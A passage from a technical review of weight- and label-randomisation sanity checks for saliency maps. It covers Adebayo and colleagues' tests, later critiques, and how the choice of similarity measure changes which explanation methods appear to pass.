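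Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and Rao and colleagues left vision transformers for later work. Several papers from 2026 include them, but often use a version of the pointing game that barely tests class discrimination. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, counting a hit if the map's highest point fell inside a box around the labelled ImageNet object. A randomly chosen point does so 61% of the time. The paper calls this test soft and relies mainly on a stricter measure, the share of a map's importance that falls inside the object's outline. It found that the methods' failures depended on the architecture.

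*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that its own method scores 0.868 on ViT-Base and 0.831 on DeiT-Base, two common transformers. It reports that the first score is 41.37% higher than that of the best competing LRP method. If this difference is relative, the competitor scored about 0.61, no better than the 61% for a random point in the earlier benchmark, although the two papers may not have used the same boxes. Most ImageNet pictures also have one main object, so a hit doesn't show that the map would mark the right object if there were several.

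When *Playing the network backward* averaged every map over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which removes differences in resolution, the gaps between the leading methods narrowed. Two versions of LRP led on a vision transformer, while one of these versions shared the lead with Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on ResNet-50. A ranking of methods on convolutional networks therefore may not hold for transformers.

The grid pointing game is a better test for these networks, and *DAVE* (2026) uses it on both conventional and B-cos vision transformers. The objection that cells influence one another is stronger for transformers, because attention lets every patch exchange information with every other patch, while a convolution mixes only neighbours. DiPart would therefore do little to separate the cells, but DiFull could still work because it passes each picture through the network separately.

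## Replacing learned weights or labels with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues keep the picture and remove what the network has learned, whereas most of the tests so far keep the trained network and change the target class or the picture. If a saliency map shows what the network learned, it should change a great deal when that learning is removed.

The weight-randomisation test replaces trained weights with random numbers. The picture, the saliency method and the architecture (the number, type and order of the layers) stay the same. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on the values of those weights.

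The label-randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a shoe may be labelled "shirt", and then trains a second network of the same architecture on them in the usual way. Because the labels no longer depend on what the pictures show, this network can only memorise which label goes with which picture. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation looks the same for a network trained on these scans as for one trained on the correct diagnoses, it cannot explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

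### The procedure

The weight test has two forms. Cascading randomisation replaces the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output layer, until the whole network is random. After the first step, the network still detects the features it learned but combines them into meaningless logits. Independent randomisation replaces the weights of one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in all the others, to find out which layers a map depends on. In both forms, the experimenter computes a map after each replacement and compares it with the original.

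Adebayo and colleagues used an Inception v3 network for the ImageNet tests and randomised it in 17 steps. They also trained two smaller networks, one with two convolutional layers and one with only fully connected layers, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The two networks reached 99.2% and 98.7% accuracy on the MNIST test digits. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

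In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", the label test used small networks trained on shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95%. Accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The high training accuracy matters because a network that had failed to fit the shuffled labels might differ little from an untrained one, and the test would then partly repeat the weight test. The paper does not include a label test on ImageNet, so its label-test results come only from small grayscale images.

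They measured similarity in four ways: Spearman correlation of the signed values, Spearman correlation of the absolute values, SSIM, and Pearson correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides a map into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and records the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, so the HOG correlation is high when the lines in two maps run in the same directions.

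### Which maps changed

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed on any network or dataset, even when all the weights were random. These maps also stayed almost the same under independent randomisation, whichever layer the researchers replaced.

Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, and to a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist looking at the second map would have no sign that it came from an untrained network.

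With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several blocks were randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still marked the same places, but the signs there no longer correlated with the original ones.

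Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed near the top of the range, as did those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM would have seemed to fail if SSIM had been the only measure. Its scores were probably high because its map is a coarse grid stretched over the whole image, while the SSIM window was only five pixels wide. A stretched map is nearly flat within such a small window, and SSIM gives two flat windows a high score if their brightness is similar.

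### Why the outline survives

In a gradient times input map, a pixel with value zero gets zero importance whatever the network computes. Suppose a picture has four pixels with the values (0, 0, 5, 1). The gradients at the last two pixels are 1 and −1 in the trained network, and −1 and 1 in the randomised network. The gradients at the first two can have any value.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
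|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| Absolute values, both maps | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The absolute maps are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. The signed ranks are (2.5, 2.5, 4, 1) for the trained network and (2.5, 2.5, 1, 4) for the random one, which gives a correlation of −1. The third pixel is the brightest in both absolute maps because it is the brightest in the picture.

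Exact reversal is a special case. Unrelated random gradients would give signed correlations that average zero, as in the experiment, but the absolute correlation can still be very high. If a share $p$ of the pixels is exactly zero, the rest are equally bright and the two gradients are independent, the absolute rank correlation in a large picture is about

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

Multiplying gradients by the input sets every black pixel to zero, so black pixels tie for last place when two such maps are ranked by absolute value. Even if the maps rank the remaining pixels independently, their Spearman rank correlation is about 0.86 for a picture that is half black and 0.98 for one that is 80% black, as many handwritten digits are. Adebayo and colleagues checked this effect by multiplying the same picture by different random vectors instead of gradients. The picture's structure dominated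 the results, especially when most of its pixels were zero.

A linear model shows the difference between the two kinds of method more clearly. For $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, and integrated gradients gives $(x - x') \odot w$, the weights times the difference between the picture $x$ and the baseline $x'$. (The paper mistakenly includes an extra factor of one half, although the gradient equals $w$ along the whole path. The extra factor doesn't change any rank correlation.) If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise and the integrated gradients map is a noisy copy of the picture.

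A similar multiplication probably explains why Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even though Grad-CAM did. Wherever the guided backpropagation map is near zero, the product is also near zero, however much the Grad-CAM map changes.

### Shuffled labels

In the label test, gradient maps and their averaged version, SmoothGrad, changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps changed too and broke up into more separate regions.

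The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time. But the map for a handwritten zero still showed positive importance across most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros. The integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in sign, and the shape of the digit remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

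The size of these changes is hard to judge without another reference value. Two networks trained on the true labels from different random starts will also produce somewhat different maps. A change after label shuffling is informative only if it exceeds that difference.

### Edge detectors and a single random convolution

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps of three photographs with edge maps, which don't depend on any trained model. Measured by SSIM, the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge maps. These methods' maps had also barely changed when the weights were randomized. In another comparison, they erased everything but the edges from a picture and recomputed the maps. The new maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much like the old ones.

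To find out where the edges come from, they analysed a very small network. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey picture, replaces negative outputs with zero and adds up the rest. With $a_{ij} = 1$ where the filter's output is positive and 0 where it is negative, the gradient at a pixel away from the border is a sum over its neighbourhood:

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

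The paper doesn't fully specify the filter's orientation, but this doesn't affect the argument. The gradient at a pixel depends on the image only through which units around that pixel are active. In a uniform area, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some units can switch state, which changes the gradient.

A row of pixels is enough to show this. Take a filter with the arbitrary weights (−2, 1, 2) and a row in which the brightness falls from 5 to 1. On the bright side the filter's output is 5 and on the dark side it is 1, so the units there are active. At the two positions next to the step, the outputs are −3 and −7, and those units are inactive. Ignoring the ends of the row, the gradients are:

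| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even without training, the gradient differs from 1 only around the step. If the brightness rose from 1 to 5 instead, all the units would stay active and this filter would miss the edge. A layer with many random filters would usually detect both kinds of edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in stacks of convolutional layers, but they prove it only for one layer.

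A saliency method can produce masks that look like edge maps without being an edge detector. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. Because its masks resemble edge maps, the paper repeats the whole search on fully randomised networks for 100 ImageNet pictures. An edge detector would return the same masks for the trained and randomised networks, but the SEAMS masks had an average Pearson correlation of 0.278. When each mask was reduced to the pixels above 0.5, the overlap was only 4.2% of the combined area.

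### What a failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues describe a failure as an invariance, meaning that the explanation stays the same when the model or the data changes. Whether this disqualifies a method depends on the task. Debugging a network requires a map that responds to its weights, so a method that fails the weight test is unsuitable. A method that fails the label test is unsuitable for explaining the relationship the network learned between images and labels, or for finding outliers in the data.

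A saliency method that fails these randomization tests could still reveal something about the architecture. Untrained convolutional networks can help with tasks such as removing noise from photos, so their structure contains useful assumptions about images. Adebayo and colleagues would therefore allow such a method only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

Passing the weight and label randomization tests is less informative than failing them. Random noise, redrawn for every map, would pass both, because the correlation between maps would be near zero. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand. Adebayo and colleagues present their paper as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

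### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. A saliency map can explain either the name or one coordinate of the box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the weight test on three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0) using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each.

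In one test, researchers inspected maps for 15 detections and scored six visible features, such as whether the randomised network's map looked like an edge map, still marked only the object, or had changed in texture. Each feature added or subtracted one point, and any method that had gained at least one point received another. The highest possible score was 7, which indicated the greatest sensitivity to the weights.

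| Detector | Guided backpropagation, both versions | Integrated gradients, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation, which failed on every classifier in the original study, got the highest score on EfficientDet-D0. The method differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLU units, and this detector has none, so here it computes the ordinary gradient. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

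The scores are rough because all twelve combinations got a point for a change in the map's range of values, which can happen even if the map marks the same places. On Faster R-CNN, SSIM stayed high for guided backpropagation because the randomised network produced a checkerboard pattern that resembled the original map's, although it had shifted. The paper also contradicts itself. According to its results section, all the methods pass the weight test, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 produces maps that pass.

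The label test used an SSD detector trained on sonar images of marine debris with random class labels and noisy box positions. None of the saliency methods failed the test, but for some objects only the strength and texture of the map changed.

### Partial randomisation and the choice of measure

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights. They apply versions of LRP, LayerCAM and the gradient, called SplitLRP, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, to the rewritten network. To test these methods, they randomised only the last three layers of VGG16, so every convolutional layer kept its trained weights. The table gives the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, with ranges where they tested several versions of a method.

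| Method | Signed Spearman | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| Deconvnet | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| SplitGrad | 0.149 to 0.711 | 0.677 to 0.795 | 0.091 to 0.306 |
| SplitCAM | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.148 to 0.319 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |

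SplitLRP ranked pixels in almost exactly the same order after the network had lost its ability to classify. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to the very large gradients that build up with non-negative weights. It is also what one would expect from the convergence that Sixt and colleagues described for such weights. Yet judged by SSIM alone, SplitLRP maps seem to have changed more than gradient-times-input maps. SSIM compares brightness and contrast, so it can fall when pixel values change but their order does not.

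Zimmermann and Loho also write that SplitCAM and SplitGrad maps changed more than those of all the older methods. The table supports this only for SSIM. By rank correlation, gradient times input changed more than every version of either method, and by HOG, so did the plain gradient.

Cosine similarity can mislead in the opposite direction, by making different maps look alike. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer that produces its own saliency map. After full randomisation, the new map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the rank correlation between patches had become negative. The top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the chance level of 0.10. Two smooth maps without negative values can have a cosine near 1 because most of each map is a similar, nearly even background.

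Some recent papers use measures chosen with such problems in mind. *Playing the network backward* reports absolute Spearman and HOG scores after full randomisation and leaves out SSIM. But absolute Spearman can miss a complete loss of sign information, as the four-pixel example shows.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) replaces the weights in ten randomly chosen layers and defines the change in the saliency map as one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the original and new maps. This treats correlations of −1 and 1 alike, so a map with every sign reversed would count as unchanged. The paper's other check shuffles the image's pixels and measures how much the map changes. An edge map would also change, even though it doesn't use the network, so this check cannot show whether a saliency map depends on the network.

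The first step of a cascade is also almost certain to change the map when the randomised weights are part of the map's formula. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) presents a transformer whose map comes from applying the final classifier to each patch's contribution. As would be expected, randomising that classifier reduced the rank and Pearson correlations with the original map to below 0.5. Randomising further layers made little difference.

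### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on crop images

In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) ran a full cascade on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network they had trained to recognise 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves. They used 40 pictures of apple leaves and measured the Spearman correlation between the randomised network's maps and the original maps.

| Part of the network with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
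|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Down to block 14 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Down to block 10 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| Down to block 6 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map depends on the structure of the image rather than on what the classifier learned. The first two rows are weak evidence for this, because most of the network still has its trained weights, which may keep the SmoothGrad map stable. The last row is a better test of dependence on the image alone, and SmoothGrad's correlation there is 0.256, only moderately above Grad-CAM's 0.177.

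The same study provides the reference value missing from the label test. Saini and Manikandan also trained versions of the network with the training pictures divided among five simulated farms, and compared their maps with the original network's on 380 pictures. For Grad-CAM, the average correlations between trained networks were 0.74 to 0.76, far above the 0.39 after randomising the classifier. For SmoothGrad, they were 0.61 to 0.67, below the 0.75 after randomising the classifier. Randomising the classifier therefore changed SmoothGrad maps less than switching to another trained network did. The two comparisons used different sets of pictures, but the contrast between the methods is large.

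The cascade also affected how Saini and Manikandan interpreted their other results. The brightest point of the SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in 61.6% of pictures, compared with 32.0% for Grad-CAM and about 15.6% by chance. Saini and Manikandan advise caution about SmoothGrad's higher score because diseased spots contrast strongly with healthy leaf, so a method that responds mainly to contrast would also find them.

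## What passing or failing a randomisation test proves

In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, guided backpropagation maps hardly changed after random numbers had replaced all of a network's weights. The conclusion that guided backpropagation doesn't explain the network depends on four premises:

1. Randomising the weights removes what the network had learned.
2. A map that explains the network must then change.
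3. The similarity measure registers the changes that matter.
4. The pictures and the task do not themselves force the two maps to look alike.

Later work disputes all four. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from two tests that ranked saliency methods differently. The first replaced the 30 regions each map ranked highest with patches from a blurred copy of the picture and measured how far the class probability fell. On three ImageNet networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation did worse than those three on the second test, which randomised the weights.

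The two tests can disagree. Blurring removes edges and texture, so a map that outlines the sharpest details could score well on the blurring test without depending on what the network learned. The comparison did not include an edge map to check this. But because of the conflict, Binder and colleagues looked for reasons why an accurate map might change little after randomisation, and found several.

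### Random layers on top of trained ones

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of its steps. The network is then $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random upper ones. If $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, the network can't depend on it either, whatever $g$ is. An accurate map gives that pixel zero importance both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

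Binder and colleagues showed this on VGG-16 by keeping the weights up to layer 12 and randomising the rest with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, the surface of a lake, grass and bare skin stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish, a flagstick and a ball stayed marked, with positive or negative values. Uniform surfaces already had little relevance in maps computed for the summed activations at layer 12, which don't involve the random layers.

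Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives input from $n_L$ strongly active units and $n_S$ weakly active ones, and every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. The new weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is at most

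$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With groups of equal size and equal activations, this is 25%. If the strong activations are five times as large, it falls to about 6%. It rises to 17% if there are also nine times as many weak units, because many small contributions can add up. The theorem covers only a single unit. For whole networks, Binder and colleagues rely on their example maps. The theorem also concerns only the size of the contributions. Random weights can still reverse their signs, so the argument is stronger for maps of absolute values than for signed maps.

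Skip connections preserve even more. In a ResNet, each block adds its input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the block's weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last block of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. LRP can separate the relevance that passes through the skip connection from the relevance that passes through the weights. The relevance through the weights changed a great deal, but it was the smaller part, so the map as a whole barely changed. A completely different map would have been wrong, because the network still computed nearly the same thing.

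These results show that partial randomisation leaves much of what the network has learned intact, even if the network can no longer classify. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that randomising only the top or only the bottom layer cut the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much a map should change.

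The objection does not apply to the last step of a cascade, where every layer is random. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even then. The random network still has the same architecture as the trained one, and that can be enough to mark edges, as the single random filter in the previous section showed.

Randomising the network from the bottom layer up removes the trained features first. When Hedström and colleagues compared this with top-down randomisation, SSIM fell faster from the bottom up for all the methods they tested, including guided backpropagation and LRP with the positive rule. But both orders end with a fully random network, so the order can affect only the steps in between. The order also had little effect on how the methods ranked.

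### Signs, input values and smooth maps

According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that the original test used maps without signs, and that integrated gradients passes when the maps keep their signs. The original paper includes both comparisons, and the signed rank correlation did drop to zero, so the disagreement is about which comparison should count. If users see a heatmap of absolute values, they will interpret the surviving outline of the bird, and the failure is relevant. If the display shows positive and negative evidence in different colours, the signed comparison is closer to what users see.

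Hedström and colleagues take absolute values for the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues and for SmoothGrad, where they consider the sign meaningless. They keep only positive values for Grad-CAM and leave the signs in other methods' maps unchanged.

Scaling a map for display can also distort the comparison. Dividing by the largest value makes the result depend on one extreme pixel, which can differ greatly between two otherwise similar maps. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the root mean square, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2}$, where $e_i$ is the value at pixel $i$ and $n$ is the number of pixels. This keeps "no contribution" at zero and gives all maps the same mean squared value.

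Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity between original and randomised maps comes from multiplying by the input. They ran a cascading randomisation test on an Inception network, using the usual version of integrated gradients and a version without this multiplication. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. The signed Spearman correlation did not reveal this difference, because it was close to zero for both versions after the first step.

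Kokhlikyan and colleagues found a different pattern in text. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and computed the importance of each word. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity with the original explanation was near zero, with or without the multiplication. Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and the method sums the importance of those numbers. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that positive and negative values cancel in this sum. The lists also lack the strong spatial structure of a picture. The form of the input can therefore make the same method appear to depend on the weights of one model but not on those of another.

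They recommend comparing maps with and without multiplication by the input. If the multiplication is left out permanently, the values no longer add up to the change in the score. A black pixel contributes nothing to a linear model whatever the weights are, so two contribution maps that both give zero to a black background are both correct. Their similarity there is not a flaw in the method, but it provides no information about the weights.

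Cosine similarity can also hide a change, as it did for the built-in map in *qZACH-ViT*. The other methods' results in the same check, again after full randomisation, show how much a verdict can depend on the measure. Attention rollout follows the attention weights through the transformer's layers, and the gradient version also uses the class gradient.

| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
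|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

Measured by cosine, integrated gradients changed the most and gradient attention rollout the least. Measured by overlap of the top patches, integrated gradients changed less than every method except attention rollout. The paper calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its measures, but its figures support this only for cosine and a measure of divergence between the maps. The check used 28 maps per method, so small differences between the rows mean little.

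Unrelated maps can easily have such high cosines. If the values in each of two unrelated maps vary around their mean with a standard deviation of $v$ times that mean, the cosine between the maps is about $1/(1+v^2)$, which is 0.96 at $v = 0.2$.

### Noise gets the best score

The measures can also make a map seem more sensitive than it is. Binder and colleagues prove that if two maps have fixed means and cannot be negatively correlated, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when their covariance is zero. The minimum is at most

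$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a window and $C_2$ is the small constant from the SSIM formula. Spearman correlation has the same property, as does the mean squared difference between scaled maps. Independent noise therefore gets the best possible score on all three, unless negative correlations occur.

Adding some noise to a method's maps also helps it pass the test. Suppose its maps for the trained and the random network have a correlation of 0.8. Adding independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map itself, lowers the correlation to 0.4. Noise with three times the variance lowers it to 0.2. The method now appears much more sensitive to the weights, although the informative part of each map is unchanged.

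This matters for real methods because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so abruptly that their statistics resemble noise. After randomisation, the scaled squared difference for the gradient and integrated gradients was close to 2, the value for two uncorrelated maps that average zero. Computing a map twice would expose redrawn noise but not this problem, because the gradient is exactly the same both times, and its noise-like detail changes only when the weights or the picture change.

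Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a map but cannot rank the methods that pass. A similarity of 0.1 is no better than one of 0.3 if noise accounts for the difference. They accept Adebayo and colleagues' basic claim that an explanation should change when the model's weights, and with them its behaviour, are changed.

### Pictures that leave the map no choice

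Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail a randomisation test for reasons unrelated to the method. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, almost everything outside the digit is black. Because nothing else varies, even a random network's output depends on the digit, so accurate maps for a trained and a random network could both mark it. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs have one object in the centre.

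They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what an untrained one responds to. In the simplest task, they deleted the lower half of each digit with probability one half and trained a network to detect the deletion. For intact digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network, even though the maps of a network trained to recognise digits do not.

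In another task, some digit images also contained a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps looked different from the random network's.

The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. In each pair, one photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other came from a group that included baboon and payphone. The pair's label was always the class from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to an accuracy of about 77%. For a pair with an espresso, the fine-tuned network's guided backpropagation map had positive values only on the espresso. Maps for a random network and for the original network without fine-tuning had positive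 values on both photographs.

The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and it covers only guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. But the examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. They also fit Gu and Tresp's finding that its maps retain some spatial information about the class.

Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem as confounding, because the task determines both the trained weights and the pictures in the test. To correct for it, they average the effect of training over possible tasks $t$:

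$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,\big[E(x, M_t) - E(x, M')\big]$$

Here $E(x, M)$ is the map for picture $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The experiments show that the effect of training on the map varies between tasks. This does not seem to be confounding, because the experimenter keeps the picture fixed while changing the weights, so the task cannot influence the map through the choice of picture.

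An average over tasks can hide this variation. If a map responds to training on paired photographs but not on ordinary ones, the average is still above zero and the method passes. But a radiologist with a single X-ray needs to know how the method behaves on single X-rays, and success on paired photographs doesn't make up for a failure there.

### Averaging the maps or measuring their entropy

Hedström and colleagues propose two changes to the weight test. The first, smooth MPRT or sMPRT, reduces the advantage of noisy maps (MPRT stands for Model Parameter Randomisation Test). It works as follows:

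1. Make 50 copies of the picture and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute a map for every copy on the trained network and average the 50 maps.
3. Do the same on the randomised network, with the same noisy copies.
4. Compare the two averages with SSIM.

Averaging tends to cancel detail that depends on tiny changes in the picture, while the stable part of the map remains. In tests with 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies, the results changed little beyond 50.

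The averaging strongly raised the SSIM of gradient methods and barely changed that of guided backpropagation and LRP with the positive rule, so part of the gradient methods' apparent sensitivity came from unstable detail. But the largest SSIM gap between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise removed by averaging therefore explains only a small part of that gap.

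Averaging also means the test no longer evaluates the map a user would see. It makes the plain gradient resemble SmoothGrad, so the test cannot separate the two methods well, and it requires 50 times as many maps.

The second change, efficient MPRT or eMPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It compares their complexity. The experimenter sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

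$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values spread evenly over the bins. The experimenter then randomises the whole network, computes a new map $\hat e$ and takes the relative rise in entropy:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

For example, suppose a map of 100 pixels has 90 in one bin and 10 in another, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the random network's map has 25 pixels in each of four bins, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. An edge map scores exactly 0 because it is the same for both networks. Noise that is redrawn for each network also scores about 0 because its complexity stays about the same, but it gets the best score under SSIM.

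However, a histogram does not record where the values are, so if all the importance moved from the cat to the dog, the entropy would not change and the score would be 0. The score is also based on the assumption that a random network should produce a more complex map. A method whose maps become flat after randomisation gets a negative score and can rank below noise, even though its maps depend heavily on the weights.

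Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods and a random control on four combinations of network and dataset. The rankings changed considerably between the original test and eMPRT. Guided backpropagation, which had done worse than the gradient and SmoothGrad, moved above them. No method came first on every combination. The random control ranked lower than in the original test, but in some cases it ranked above LRP with the $\varepsilon$ rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad by small margins.

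To find out whether the new tests were more reliable, they perturbed the pictures or the network's weights. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and rankings after a minor perturbation and different ones after a disruptive perturbation. They combined these criteria into a score from 0 to 1 for four groups of methods. Averaging their published scores over the groups gives:

| Test | Handwritten digits and clothing | ImageNet |
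|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| sMPRT | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| eMPRT | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The clearest improvement came from eMPRT on small greyscale images, but on ImageNet it was no more reliable than the original test on average. Guided backpropagation's change in rank is therefore weak evidence that it explains a network better than the gradient does. This change mostly shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of score.

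The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten pass when the test is treated as pass-or-fail. Without a threshold, however, even a tiny change counts as a pass.

### Comparing random networks with each other

One way to judge how much randomisation changes a saliency map is to compare the maps of several random networks with each other. These networks have the same architecture, input image and saliency method but no training, so the similarity of their maps provides a baseline. If the trained network's map is as similar to a random network's map as the random networks' maps are to each other, this comparison shows no effect of training.

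Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, used this baseline for a weather-forecasting network that passes information between points on a map of the Earth. Integrated gradients shows which earlier measurements influenced a forecast, such as the temperature at one location. They randomised all the weights with five different seeds. For a forecast during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the random networks' maps were always more similar to each other than to the trained network's maps. The result was similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors.

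The study used Pearson correlation instead of Spearman because most inputs have almost no influence on a local forecast. The many values near zero would have raised the rank correlation, as black pixels do in pictures of digits. The study also compared the explanations with the inputs. The explanations' spatial patterns had almost no correlation with the inputs, but their ranking of the weather variables was partly related to the size of the variables' values.

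Lucatelli and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients does fairly well in this setting, despite its poor results on images. Their network predicts a quantity at one place and copies one of its inputs directly to the output. Their conclusion may therefore not hold for image classifiers, although the procedure works for any network.

### Which failures count

Comparison with a random baseline can make a failure more convincing, but even with that baseline, a low similarity does not always mean the map passes. Four comparisons are useful together, and the invented values below illustrate the pattern for different kinds of map.

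| Map | Same network, computed twice | Two trained networks | Trained and random | Two random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outline of the picture plus learned evidence | 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient map dominated by unstable detail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redrawn noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

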